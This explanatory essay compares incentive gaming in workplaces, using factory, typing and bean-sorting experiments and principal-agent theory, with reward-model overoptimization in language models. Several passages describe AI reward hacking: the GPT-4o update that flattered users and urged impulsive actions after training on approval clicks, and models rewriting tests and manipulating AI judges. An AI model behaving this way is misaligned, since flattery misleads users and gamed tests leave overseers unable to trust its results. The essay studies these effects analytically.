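# Incentive strength and gaming in organizations compared with reward overoptimization in language models

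## What is being compared: scores, outcomes and pressure

Many organizations reward people by a number. Factories count pieces, school districts look at test results, and health insurers look at how many patients got a recommended treatment. Similarly, companies that train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, adjust the model until its answers get a high rating from an automatic judge. Each of these numbers is a proxy, a measured score that stands in for a true outcome that is harder to observe, such as a clock that works, a pupil who can read or an answer that helps.

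People and training processes can often raise the score without raising the outcome. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, when he remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more bluntly as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", a wording that Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. The law doesn't specify how fast a measure goes bad, or give any reason to expect the same rate in a workshop and in a training run.

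### A factory bonus and a chatbot update

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment run between 2009 and 2012 in five Chinese firms that make clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The 126 workers did their ordinary jobs and did not know about the experiment. At the alarm maker, for example, a worker plugged a circuit wafer into a plastic shell, stuck on a label, folded the instruction sheet and boxed everything. For one round of six to eight hours, each worker had a letter promising a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and for another round the letter only encouraged hard work.

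The researchers chose the hourly target in consultation with management and set the bonus rate for each unit above it. They based both on output in an earlier round without a bonus. The firms wanted units without defects, but they inspected at most 5% of units and kept no record of who had made which, so a careless worker risked very little. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit. Output was 16.2% higher under the bonus than under encouragement alone, and the defect rate was 72.4% higher.

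Those averages combine two groups that responded differently. Workers on a flat hourly wage raised output by 29.0%, and their defect rate rose by 97.0%. Workers whose ordinary pay already depended on how many pieces they made raised output by only 3.7%, with no statistically significant change in defects. The journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), keeps this qualification in its abstract. The evidence for a loss of quality therefore comes from workers whose pay had not previously risen with output.

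On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI chose the reward signals and their weights. The new signal rewarded answers that users liked, but OpenAI also wanted answers to be correct, helpful and safe. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had launched the update after trials with a small number of users looked good, even though some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

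This is much weaker evidence than the factory case. OpenAI published no figures for how much approval rose or how much the quality of answers fell, and its own early assessment attributed the problem to several changes acting together, including the clicks.

Gaming here means raising the measured score by acts that do not serve the true outcome, whether or not anyone intends it. A worker who raises the count by rushing the label is gaming, and so is a model that flatters more often as a result of its training. When the gaming is intended, "deliberate gaming" is the better term.

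### Reward models and the distance from the reference policy

A reward model predicts which answers people prefer. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train the reward model on many such pairs to give each answer a score, and the difference between two scores predicts the choice. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. An answer that scores one point higher therefore has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The scale's zero point is arbitrary because the probability depends only on the difference between scores.

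Developers can push this score up in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model rates them, and training repeatedly makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest rating, with no further training of the language model. The pressure on the score grows with n, from none at n = 1 to a good deal at n = 1,000.

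Either way, the answers that come out differ from what the model would have produced before. That earlier model, seen as a probability distribution over possible answers, is the reference policy. KL divergence, written K, measures how far the optimized answers have moved from it. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the answers the optimized model gives:

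K = Σ p_new · ln(p_new / p_old)

Suppose half of the reference policy's replies to a prompt are blunt and half are flattering. After training, nine in ten are flattering. Then K = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If training had changed nothing, K would be zero.

For best-of-n, researchers can calculate K from a formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, instead of estimating it. K is 0.19 for two draws, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand. It behaves like a squared distance, so researchers often work with its square root, d, which is 0.44, 2.4 and 3.2 for the same three cases. Going from a thousand draws to sixty thousand therefore increases the distance by only about 30%. Developers who use reinforcement learning commonly subtract a multiple of K, called a "KL penalty", from the reward to keep the model near its starting point.

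The formula and the square root both come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study that measured overoptimization in language models. Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every level of optimization pressure, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against a small model and recorded the gold model's ratings, which the optimization did not use. To make the ratings comparable, they set the reference policy's average score to zero and rescaled them. As the pressure increased, the gold rating first rose and then fell. The set-up cannot capture any difference between the gold model and actual people.

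The models in that study belong to the GPT-3 generation, but its methods are still in use. The current version (September 2026) of Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still covers training a reward model, then using it for rejection sampling (another name for best-of-n) and reinforcement learning. Developers now have more sources for the score. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey training in which another AI system judges the output, or a program checks a sum or runs tests on code. They treat all of these as imperfect stand-ins for what developers want.

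In the factory, the counterpart to this pressure is incentive strength, b, which is how much a worker's reward rises per extra unit of measured score. Even a generous hourly wage has b = 0, because it doesn't rise with the score. The Fujian bonus raised b from zero to a positive value for flat-wage workers once they passed the target, and it increased an already positive b for piece-rate workers.

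### A widening gap and a falling outcome

People who cite Goodhart's law tend to conflate two claims. One is that as pressure grows, so does the gap, which is the improvement in the measured score minus the improvement in the true outcome, in comparable units. The other is that the true outcome itself falls.

The gap between the score and the outcome can widen while the outcome improves. In an invented example, mild pressure improves the score by 10 points and the outcome by 8, while strong pressure improves the score by 30 and the outcome by 14. The gap grows from 2 points to 16, but the outcome is still better under strong pressure. A manager would therefore reduce the pressure if judging by the gap, but maintain it if judging by the outcome.

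If the final outcome is 5 instead of 14, the outcome falls from 8 to 5 as the score rises from 10 to 30. Overoptimization is the range where the score rises while the outcome falls. The outcome is still above where it started, and the scheme would do net harm only if the final outcome were negative.

The first pattern also appears in a mathematical model by Majka and El-Mhamdi, in which the score is the goal plus a discrepancy. They examine how the average goal changes among cases whose score exceeds a threshold as that threshold rises. If the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 2 and 1, the average goal rises by about two points for every three-point increase in a high threshold. The gap between score and goal grows without limit, but the outcome never declines. Among the cases above the threshold, the correlation between score and goal shrinks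 toward zero. The measure therefore stops being a good one, as in the adage, but raising the threshold still increases the average goal. They call this the benign form. In the strong form, the average goal falls to its minimum, which can happen when the discrepancy produces extreme values far more often than the goal does.

Which claim the factory supports depends on what counts as the outcome. Care per unit clearly fell among flat-wage workers, but the number of sound units may have risen. If 2% of units were defective without the bonus (an invented figure) and each unit could have only one defect, 100 units would contain 98 sound ones. With the average effects of the bonus, output would be 116 units with a defect rate of 3.4%, of which 112 would be sound. The firm would get 14 more good alarms and 2 more bad ones, and whether it is better off depends on what a bad alarm costs. Without a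 price on defects, pieces and defects are not in comparable units, so there is no gap to compute.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Several different things can separate a score from an outcome. The usual classification comes from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*:

- Regressional: selecting on a noisy score also selects for luck, so the winners' outcomes are lower than their scores suggest.
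- Extremal: hard selection reaches unusual cases, where the score and the outcome no longer go together as they did in ordinary ones.
- Causal: whoever is in charge acts on the score, or on something connected to it, in a way that does not carry through to the outcome, like a teacher who alters the marks.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the score, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

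*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The players it gets are better than average, but not as good as their height would suggest. Gao and colleagues point out that when the noise is normally distributed, this kind of error widens the gap between score and outcome but cannot make the outcome fall. They had observed a fall, which they attributed mostly to the extremal kind, in which optimized answers had drifted away from the reward model's training data.

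Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the categories overlap. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that "regressional" does not seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. The complaint about breadth has some merit in the factory case. Manheim and Garrabrant class bonuses that change what workers aim for as adversarial, alongside outright corruption of a measure, although a worker who skimps on labels is hardly an adversary. Still, the categories show a difficulty for any comparison, because the factory result is adversarial and the 2022 reward-model result is mainly extremal. Gao and colleagues left out adversarial effects because they thought their models were too weak to produce them. That exclusion is now out of date, since Wang and colleagues list test rewriting and manipulation of judges among the patterns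 they survey.

### Three grades of similarity

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue that such cases come from one mechanism and are not just superficially alike. Intermediate answers are also possible. Organizations and language models might share a direction, a functional form or a mechanism, and each similarity needs its own evidence.

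The weakest claim is that pressure works in the same direction in both domains, raising the score without a matching improvement in the outcome. Comparing two levels of pressure can show this, provided someone measures the outcome in a way that isn't rewarded, as the secret inspectors did in Fujian and the gold judge did in the reward-model experiments. It also helps if who faces the pressure, and when, is random, as it was for the factory workers, because firms that pay bonuses may otherwise differ in other ways from firms that don't. Anyone making this claim must also specify whether the gap between score and outcome widens or the outcome itself falls, since finding one in each domain would not show a shared direction in any interesting sense.

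Two settings share a functional form if the same kind of equation relates pressure to outcome in both. Testing this requires measuring the outcome at many levels of pressure and comparing how well different equations fit. Two levels are not enough, because a straight line, a plateau and a hump can all pass through two points. Predicting new data is a stronger test. Gao and colleagues settled on their equation for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000 and only afterwards ran the experiment out to n = 60,000. Hong and colleagues compared one bonus scheme per session with none, which was the right design for their question but cannot show the shape of the relationship.

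The horizontal axes also use different units. Pay is measured in yuan per unit and KL divergence in nats, and the shape of a curve depends on the scale. For example, a parabola plotted against d is no longer a parabola when the same data are plotted against K. Two curves can therefore be said to have the same shape only under some rule for converting one kind of pressure into the other.

The two domains share a mechanism if the same cause produces the shortfall in both, which curve fitting alone cannot establish. Testing this requires changing the suspected cause and checking whether the shortfall responds as predicted in both domains. If the shortfall comes from luck in a noisy score, averaging several independent measurements should narrow it for both workers and models. Hong and colleagues explain their result by effort: being careful takes more effort when working faster, so workers take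 less care. If so, a bonus should not reduce quality in a job where speed and care do not compete. If a reward model fails on answers unlike those it was trained on, new human comparisons of those answers should repair it, but there is no obvious reason why they would help a worker who is short of time.

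## What incentive theory predicts as pay per unit rises

Hong and colleagues explain the extra defects by saying that workers who hurry take less care. This explanation comes from principal–agent theory, a branch of economics. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent, such as a worker, to do something, but cannot see how hard the agent is trying. The principal can see a score, though, and can pay a fixed wage plus an amount b for each unit of the score.

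In the oldest version of the theory, raising b does no damage to the outcome. The worker has one task, and the score is simply the outcome plus some luck. The worker puts in effort until a little more of it would cost as much, in tiredness or lost leisure, as it brings in pay. A higher b therefore means more effort and a better outcome. The only drawback is that the worker's income depends more on luck, and people who dislike risk want compensation for bearing it. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives the best rate for a unit worth 1 to the employer:

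b* = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

Here r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the luck, and c″ is how fast extra effort becomes more unpleasant. If r or σ² is zero, b* is 1, so the worker should receive the full value of every extra unit.

Many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good figures for output, which incentive theory had trouble explaining. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, proposed that they do so because most jobs contain more than one task, and the employer can measure some tasks much better than others.

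### Tasks that compete for attention

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a school that pays teachers by test results. The test measures basic skills but not reasoning, and a teacher has to divide effort between the two. The effect of this pay on reasoning depends on whether extra effort on basic skills makes effort on reasoning harder for the teacher, which they write as C₁₂. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and a higher b draws effort away from reasoning. Since the school can't reward reasoning directly, it can then use pay to get more reasoning only by rewarding test results less.

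The best rate is then:

b* = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills and on reasoning, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each kind of effort becomes more unpleasant as teachers do more of that kind alone. If C₁₂ is zero and B₁ is 1, the formula reduces to the one-task version. As C₁₂ grows, the numerator shrinks. If it becomes negative, the school would want to fine teachers for good test results. Teachers could avoid the fine by letting the results slip, so the practical answer is b = 0, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

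As long as the teacher does some of both tasks, a small increase in b improves the true outcome if the top line of the formula is positive and worsens it if the top line is negative.

In an example with invented numbers, the outcome follows a V as the bonus rises, the opposite of a hump. A unit of reasoning is worth three units of basic skills, and the teacher likes both kinds of work enough to do some of each without a bonus. For each task, the marginal cost of effort is the effort already spent on it, plus half the effort spent on the other task, minus 1 for the enjoyment. With no bonus, the teacher puts 0.67 units into each, for an outcome of 2.67. At b = 1, basic skills get 2 units and reasoning gets nothing, so the outcome falls to 2. Beyond that point, effort on reasoning can't fall any further, so the outcome rises with effort on basic skills and reaches 3 at b = 2.

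If the tasks are complements, C₁₂ is negative, and effort on one makes the other easier. Changing "plus half" to "minus half" in the example gives an outcome of 8 without a bonus and 11.3 at b = 1, because paying for basic skills now produces more reasoning as well. In such a job, a strong incentive on an incomplete score is a good idea. The formula includes how the tasks interact in the teacher's own costs, but not whether they complement each other in value to the pupil.

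In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. A job done with no effort on those is worth nothing. The builder's costs depend only on total hours, so the tasks are perfect substitutes. With any positive b for punctuality, however small, the builder puts every hour into punctuality, so the value of the job drops to zero and stays there as b rises. A fixed price is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

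This result relies on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that the builder enjoys working up to some number of hours and, within that limit, will divide those hours however the homeowner asks. Without that goodwill, the builder would do no work for a fixed price.

The factory results fit the theory loosely. The extra defects came from the flat-wage workers, whose b had been zero. The piece-rate workers may have become as careless as they were going to get long before the researchers arrived. But they hardly raised their output either, so perhaps the bonus didn't affect them much.

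### A score that rewards the wrong mixture

Weak incentives can also be best when tasks don't compete for attention. George Baker showed in 1992 that a score that gives the wrong weight to different actions is enough to justify them, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk. Gibbons presents a simple version of the model that omits risk.

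The worker chooses an amount of effort for each of two actions, written as a vector a = (a₁, a₂). A second vector, g, lists how much a unit of each action adds to the score, and a third, f, lists how much it adds to the true outcome. On average, then:

- score = g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂
- true outcome = f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂
- cost of effort = |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂²)/2

The worker chooses a to maximize b(g·a) − |a|²/2. One more unit of action 1 adds bg₁ to pay and a₁ to the burden of effort, so the worker increases action 1 until a₁ = bg₁. The same holds for action 2, so a = bg. The worker's effort is proportional to the score's weights and does not depend on f.

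Substituting a = bg into the first two lines gives a score of b|g|² and a true outcome of b(f·g), both linear in b. If f·g is positive, raising b improves the true outcome at every level of pay, though the gap between the score and the outcome may widen.

So why would anyone call an incentive too strong in this model? Economists judge it by the surplus, which is the outcome minus the cost of the effort that went into it. Pay drops out of the surplus because it only moves money from one party to the other. The surplus is

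b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

and this does have the shape of an inverted U, with its peak at b* = f·g/|g|². Past the peak, extra effort still improves the outcome, but by less than it costs the worker.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), uses a case in which the score counts two activities equally, but only the first is worth anything to the employer. The second is manipulation. With g = (1, 1) and f = (1, 0), the score is 2b, the outcome is b and the surplus is b − b². Half of the worker's effort goes into manipulation at every value of b, and the cost of that effort reduces the surplus. The surplus peaks at 0.25 when b = 0.5 and returns to zero at b = 1. At b = 2 it is −2, even though the outcome has risen to 2, four times its level at b = 0.5.

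Gibbons also writes the best rate as (|f|/|g|)cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. The first factor adjusts for scale, so the employer should pay less per point if effort moves the score a lot and the outcome a little. The second factor measures alignment. At the best rate, the surplus is cos²θ times what the employer could get by paying for the outcome directly. In Holmström's case the angle is 45 degrees, so half of the possible surplus is lost.

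A measure can be correlated with a firm's goal without being aligned with it, a point Gibbons credits to Baker. A division's accounting earnings and its firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle moves both. Paying a manager for earnings would still encourage the manager to neglect anything that benefits the firm only in the long run. A high correlation in past data therefore doesn't guarantee that a measure will still track the goal once people are paid for it.

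The gold rating that Gao and colleagues plotted is an outcome, with no cost of effort subtracted, so its counterpart in Baker's model is the outcome curve, b(f·g), rather than the hump-shaped surplus curve. The outcome curve is a straight line, so the standard model has no setting in which the outcome first rises and then falls. The line can slope downward if f·g is negative, as when the score mostly rewards harmful acts, but then the outcome gets worse from the first cent of incentive pay, and a sensible employer would offer none.

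### A workplace where the outcome turns down

Predicting that rise and fall requires another assumption. Holmström remarks that a worker may feel a "moral dislike" of manipulation, and this dislike can produce the pattern if it varies from person to person. The following example is hypothetical.

Each worker chooses an amount of honest effort e, with disutility e²/2, and an amount of gaming m, with disutility tm + m²/2. The worker's reluctance to game, t, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the workforce. The score is e + m. The true outcome is e − 2m, so a unit of gaming destroys twice as much as a unit of honest effort creates.

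Every worker chooses e = b. Each unit of gaming earns b and the first unit costs t, so a worker games only when b exceeds t, choosing m = b − t. At b = 0.3, for example, the 30% of workers with t below 0.3 game. Average gaming across all workers is b²/2 for any b up to 1, so the average score is b + b²/2 and the average outcome is b − b².

| b | Average score | Average true outcome | Average surplus |
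|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.19 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.83 |

The outcome peaks at b = 0.5. From there to b = 1, the score more than doubles while the outcome falls back to its starting level, so this is overoptimization in the full sense. The surplus peaks earlier, at about b = 0.30. Between 0.30 and 0.5, an employer who looks only at the outcome sees it improve as pay per unit rises, although the extra effort costs workers more than it produces.

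The outcome rises and then falls only if a unit of gaming destroys more than a unit of honest effort adds, and something holds people back from gaming while pay is low. Raising b slightly brings the same extra honest effort from everyone and an equal amount of extra gaming from each worker who already games. The outcome stops rising when the share of workers who game reaches 1/h, where h is the harm done by a unit of gaming. In the example h is 2, so this happens when half of them game. If h is 1 or less, the outcome never falls, even once everybody is gaming. If gaming is merely useless (h = 0), the outcome equals b, a straight line, whatever people's scruples.

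The shape of the curve depends on how reluctance varies among workers. If every worker has t = 0.5, nobody games until b = 0.5, and then everybody does. The outcome rises in a straight line to 0.5, then falls in a straight line to zero at b = 1. If nobody has any reluctance, the outcome is −b and falls from the start. The parabola appears only when reluctance is spread evenly, and only up to b = 1. Beyond that point everyone is gaming, and the outcome is 1 − b. The even spread is a simplification that keeps the arithmetic short, and there is no particular reason to expect it among real workers.

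All the straight lines also depend on the quadratic costs, which make effort proportional to b. If honest effort cost e³/3 instead, it would grow with the square root of b, and without gaming the outcome would rise more and more slowly but never fall.

The shape of the curve is therefore a weak clue in organizations. A researcher who found a parabola in one firm's data would learn something about how costs and scruples are distributed in that workforce, but another firm with the same bonus scheme and different people could produce a tent-shaped curve.

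### High-powered incentives inside firms

Holmström began his career at 23 as a planner for Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. He collected the factories' figures for a large planning model that would guide investment, and soon worried that managers were shaping their numbers to get more money. He proposed charging factories for their borrowing at prices set partly by a market-like process. In the lecture he calls this proposal a failure and says attempts to "bring the market inside the firm" are generally misguided.

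More broadly, after 25 years of work on incentives, he thinks strong financial incentives within firms "can be very dysfunctional". He thinks it is usually best to avoid them, and sometimes not to pay for performance at all.

Holmström's main example is Wells Fargo, an American bank that rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers and measured their results daily. As the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts that customers didn't know about. These accounts earned the bank only about $2.6 million, against $185 million in penalties, and Holmström considers the damage to its reputation far greater still. If we count only what the accounts earned, opening them was close to useless effort and would hardly have lowered the true outcome. But h looks much larger than 1 once the penalties and the lost reputation are included. Whether a firm is in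 the harmless case or the harmful one may therefore depend on losses that come years after the bonus.

Holmström argues that firms can still motivate people in other ways. An employer can limit workers' other activities, for instance by requiring office hours or forbidding second jobs. It can also split jobs, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a fixed wage. Promotion prospects motivate people as well, though he warns that they can distort effort much as bonuses do, because bosses can see some kinds of performance more easily than others.

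Gibbons bases his judgment on models and well-chosen cases, and scandals are easier to collect than successes because bonus schemes that work are rarely investigated. He does mention one success. When a company that installs car windshields switched from salaries to piece rates, output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new scheme attracted workers who did well under it. He adds that not all jobs are as narrow or as easy to monitor as this one.

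## Experiments that vary pay and record quality or cheating

When the windshield company switched to piece rates, it changed both how hard people worked and who wanted the job. An experiment can separate these effects by randomly assigning pay to people who have already turned up. Measuring the effect on quality is harder, because workers who know their work can be checked have a reason to be careful however they are paid. Hong and colleagues suggest that this complicates most earlier field experiments, several of which found that paying for quantity left quality unchanged. They used hidden inspectors to avoid the problem.

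### The factory results in raw numbers

Of the 126 factory workers, 64 had a flat hourly wage and 62 already earned piece rates. Each worker had one round with a bonus and one with only an encouraging letter, in random order. The bonus target was about one standard deviation above average output in the earlier baseline round, so a typical worker had to work hard to earn a bonus. Bonuses were roughly 40% of base pay.

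The reported increases among flat-wage workers, 29.0% in output and 97.0% in the defect rate, are differences between logarithms, which the researchers read as percentages. This is harmless for small changes, but a log difference of 0.97 is really an increase of about 164%. The raw averages from Hong and colleagues show a much smaller increase:

| | Baseline | Letter only | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
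| Flat wage: units per hour | 67.8 | 89.4 | 117.1 |
| Flat wage: defect rate | 1.9% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Flat wage: hours at or above target | 7.9% | 51.1% | 87.1% |
| Piece rate: units per hour | 568.1 | 575.5 | 594.7 |
| Piece rate: defect rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Piece rate: hours at or above target | 14.6% | 23.2% | 30.5% |

The defect rate is the number of defects divided by the number of possible defects, because one unit can have more than one. Flat-wage workers had a defect rate about a third higher with the bonus than with the letter.

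The two calculations differ so much partly because of how the researchers handled zeros. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so they added 0.0000001 to every defect rate before taking logs. On that scale, going from a defect-free hour to a 2% defect rate counts as a rise of 12.2, while going from 2% to 4% counts as only 0.7. A fall of eight percentage points in the share of defect-free hours could therefore produce the whole 0.97. The researchers report that their results don't depend on the size of the number they added, but the raw increase of a third is easier to interpret.

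The raw figures can also replace the invented defect rate in the earlier calculation of sound units. Flat-wage workers made 87 sound units an hour with the letter and 113 with the bonus if each unit had only one possible defect, or 79 and 100 if each had five independent chances to go wrong. Ignoring what the firm paid in bonuses, the bonus would do net harm only if a bad unit cost the firm more than 16 good ones are worth in the first case, or about 3 in the second. So the true outcome probably didn't fall along with quality per unit, unless bad alarms are very expensive.

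The results for the piece-rate workers are hard to interpret. These workers reached the target in only 30.5% of hours during the bonus round, so the bonus paid them nothing the rest of the time. Many of them may have decided that the target was out of reach, in which case the bonus hardly changed the strength of their incentives. Their defect rate was only 0.1%, which also makes it hard to argue that piece rates had already made them careless. But they worked at different firms on different tasks, and nobody assigned base pay at random, so perhaps their jobs were harder to get wrong.

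Hong and colleagues' claim became more modest over the years. In the abstract of their 2013 working paper, they reported "sharp evidence" of a trade-off between quantity and quality, and said that the bonus did not affect quality among piece-rate workers. They still wrote "sharp evidence" in a May 2015 draft. In the abstract of the 2018 article, they dropped "sharp" and said that the trade-off was statistically significant only for flat-wage workers.

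The later wording is better because the data can't establish that piece-rate workers kept up their quality. Their estimated increase in the log defect rate, compared with the baseline, was 0.31 (standard error 0.45). The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 1.2, a range that includes the flat-wage estimate of 0.97. The two groups' estimates differ by about 0.66, with a standard error of roughly 0.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

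### Fines, inspections and "rational cheating"

Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013), in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, tested a piece rate with fines for mistakes, which the factory bonus did not have. They hired 60 university students in Shenzhen for a four-week internship typing survey answers into a computer, and 59 finished. Another firm had already entered and checked the same surveys, so a program could count every error.

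For the first seven working days of the experiment, the students earned a flat 50 yuan a day. For the other ten, they earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, minus a fine for errors if a manager checked their work that day. A random draw put each student on a morning shift, where managers checked the work of half the students each day, or on an afternoon shift, where they checked the work of a tenth.

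On the loosely monitored afternoon shift, the piece rate raised daily output from 14,200 to 15,900 words and the error rate from 3.54% to 3.69%, as multitask theory predicts. On the closely monitored morning shift, output rose from 11,300 to 12,200 words while the error rate fell from 3.54% to 3.37%. If we treat each error as one wrong word, correct words rose by about 12% in the afternoon and 8% in the morning.

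The increases in output are weak evidence about pay. Everyone moved to the piece rate on the same day, so some of the improvement may be practice. The two shifts' error rates diverged by 0.32 percentage points, which is better evidence because practice should have helped both shifts. But the random draw that set how closely students were monitored also set what time of day they worked. The morning shift was already typing 2,900 fewer words a day under the flat wage. Heywood and colleagues think monitoring that didn't affect pay demotivated the students, but the design can't rule out that people type more slowly in the morning.

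The fine was also very small. A student who entered 50 questionnaires with a 4% error rate would lose 3.6 yuan out of 60 if a manager checked. Reducing the error rate from 3.54% to 3.37% would save that student about 0.15 yuan on a day with a check, or 0.08 yuan on an average day in the closely monitored group. It's hard to believe anyone took more care to save 0.08 yuan. The fine may have worked by showing students that errors mattered, in which case its size is a poor measure of the incentive's strength.

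Heywood and colleagues call carelessness under loose monitoring "rational cheating", a term from a 2002 study by Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor. In that study's field experiment at a call center that solicited donations, workers cheated less when monitoring was more intense. In the workplace model where people differ in their reluctance to game, closer monitoring raises everyone's reluctance, t, and a higher piece rate raises the payoff from gaming, b. A firm can therefore raise the piece rate without getting more gaming if it also tightens monitoring enough.

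Having to spend time redoing poor work can discourage it, as a fine does. In an experiment by Lan Shi (2010), summarized by Heywood and colleagues, workers thinning trees were randomly assigned an hourly wage or a piece rate. Those on the piece rate had to redo any sampled trees that fell below the standard. They got more done than the hourly workers, with no loss of quality.

### When a piece rate raises quality too

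In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) assume that workers have to guess how well their employer can check quality, whereas the usual theory assumes that workers know. An employer who couldn't check quality would be unwise to offer a piece rate, so a worker who is offered one may conclude that this employer can check it. The worker then takes more care than under a fixed wage, even though the piece rate rewards only quantity. The paper's laboratory and field experiments show that a piece rate can raise both quantity and quality in this way.

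This is compatible with the extra defects in the factories. Hong and colleagues point out that their subjects were regular employees who knew the firms' inspection routines, unlike the temporary workers in an earlier field experiment by Al-Ubaydli's group. A bonus letter was unlikely to change an experienced packer's beliefs about inspections. If so, the benefit to quality probably fades as new workers learn that nobody complains about bad units, though showing this would take a longer experiment.

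Workers can also neglect hidden quality when b is zero, meaning their pay doesn't depend on the score. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and Gneezy, in *For love or money?*, compared piece rates with gifts, again measuring all kinds of effort without the workers' knowledge. Workers who received a generous gift put more effort into what the employer could observe and less into what it couldn't, presumably to look grateful. Incentive strength is therefore only one reason workers favor the visible part of a job.

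### Five piece rates in Malawi

Guiteras and Jack (2017), in *Productivity in Piece-Rate Labor Markets*, used five piece rates, which let them study what happens as pay per unit keeps rising. They hired people in 12 villages in rural Malawi to sort dried beans into eight categories for about six hours a day, and paid them 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 kwacha (roughly 3 to 17 US cents at the time) per unit of about 800 grams.

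Each day, every participant stated the lowest rate they would accept and then drew a rate from a jug. Anyone who drew less than their minimum did not work that day, and everyone else worked at the rate they had drawn. People had good reason to state their minimum honestly, because overstating it could not raise their rate and could lose them a day's work. Two people with the same minimum could also be paid different rates by chance. Comparing them shows the effect of pay on effort, separate from differences in the minimum pay people would accept. The analysis covers 612 workers and 1,461 days of work.

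Whenever a worker brought in a finished unit, staff took samples from two of the eight categories and counted the errors. Each day, a randomly chosen half of the participants were under quality monitoring. If either sample contained three or more errors, those workers had to correct their work before getting more beans. For everyone else, staff counted the errors after the worker had left with the next unit, and errors had no consequences.

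Guiteras and Jack summarize the results as slopes. Each additional kwacha per unit raised output by 0.018 to 0.026 units a day, depending on the statistical method, and added about 0.009 errors per unit. Over the whole range, from 5 to 25 kwacha, that is:

- about 0.4 to 0.5 more units a day, compared with an average of 7.35
- about 0.18 more errors per unit, compared with an average of 1.88

In other words, five times the pay bought 5% to 7% more sorted beans and about 10% more errors in each unit.

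Guiteras and Jack's estimate for errors is statistically significant at the 5% level, so "reduces quality slightly" would describe the effect of a higher piece rate better than their statement that it does not reduce quality. Given the estimate's standard error of 0.004, the increase over the full range of piece rates could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 0.34 errors. Most of the increase came from men, whose errors rose by about 0.021 per kwacha, which adds up to roughly a fifth of their average over the full range. Women's errors rose by about 0.005 per kwacha, too little to distinguish from zero.

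Monitoring reduced errors by more than 0.6 per unit, over three times the reduction expected from lowering the rate from 25 kwacha to 5. It also reduced output by nearly 0.6 units a day. Pay had about the same effect with and without monitoring. This is a little surprising, because workers who face no penalty for errors should be more likely to skimp on quality as the reward for speed rises. Guiteras and Jack suggest that unmonitored workers may have taken more care in return for a generous rate.

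The response may also have been weak because everyone in Malawi was on a piece rate, so the experiment had no group with b = 0. In the factories, the clearest loss of quality occurred when b rose from zero, so going from no incentive to some incentive may change behavior more than later increases do. But sorting beans and packing alarms are different jobs, and the factory workers also had a target, so we can't plot the two results on one curve.

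In a rough calculation, Guiteras and Jack found that the most profitable contract for the employer combined the lowest pay rate with monitoring. Higher rates increased output, but not by enough to cover the extra pay.

### How many levels of pay

The table leaves out the experiments by Al-Ubaydli's group, which used several designs. The factory percentages come from the raw averages with the letter and with the bonus.

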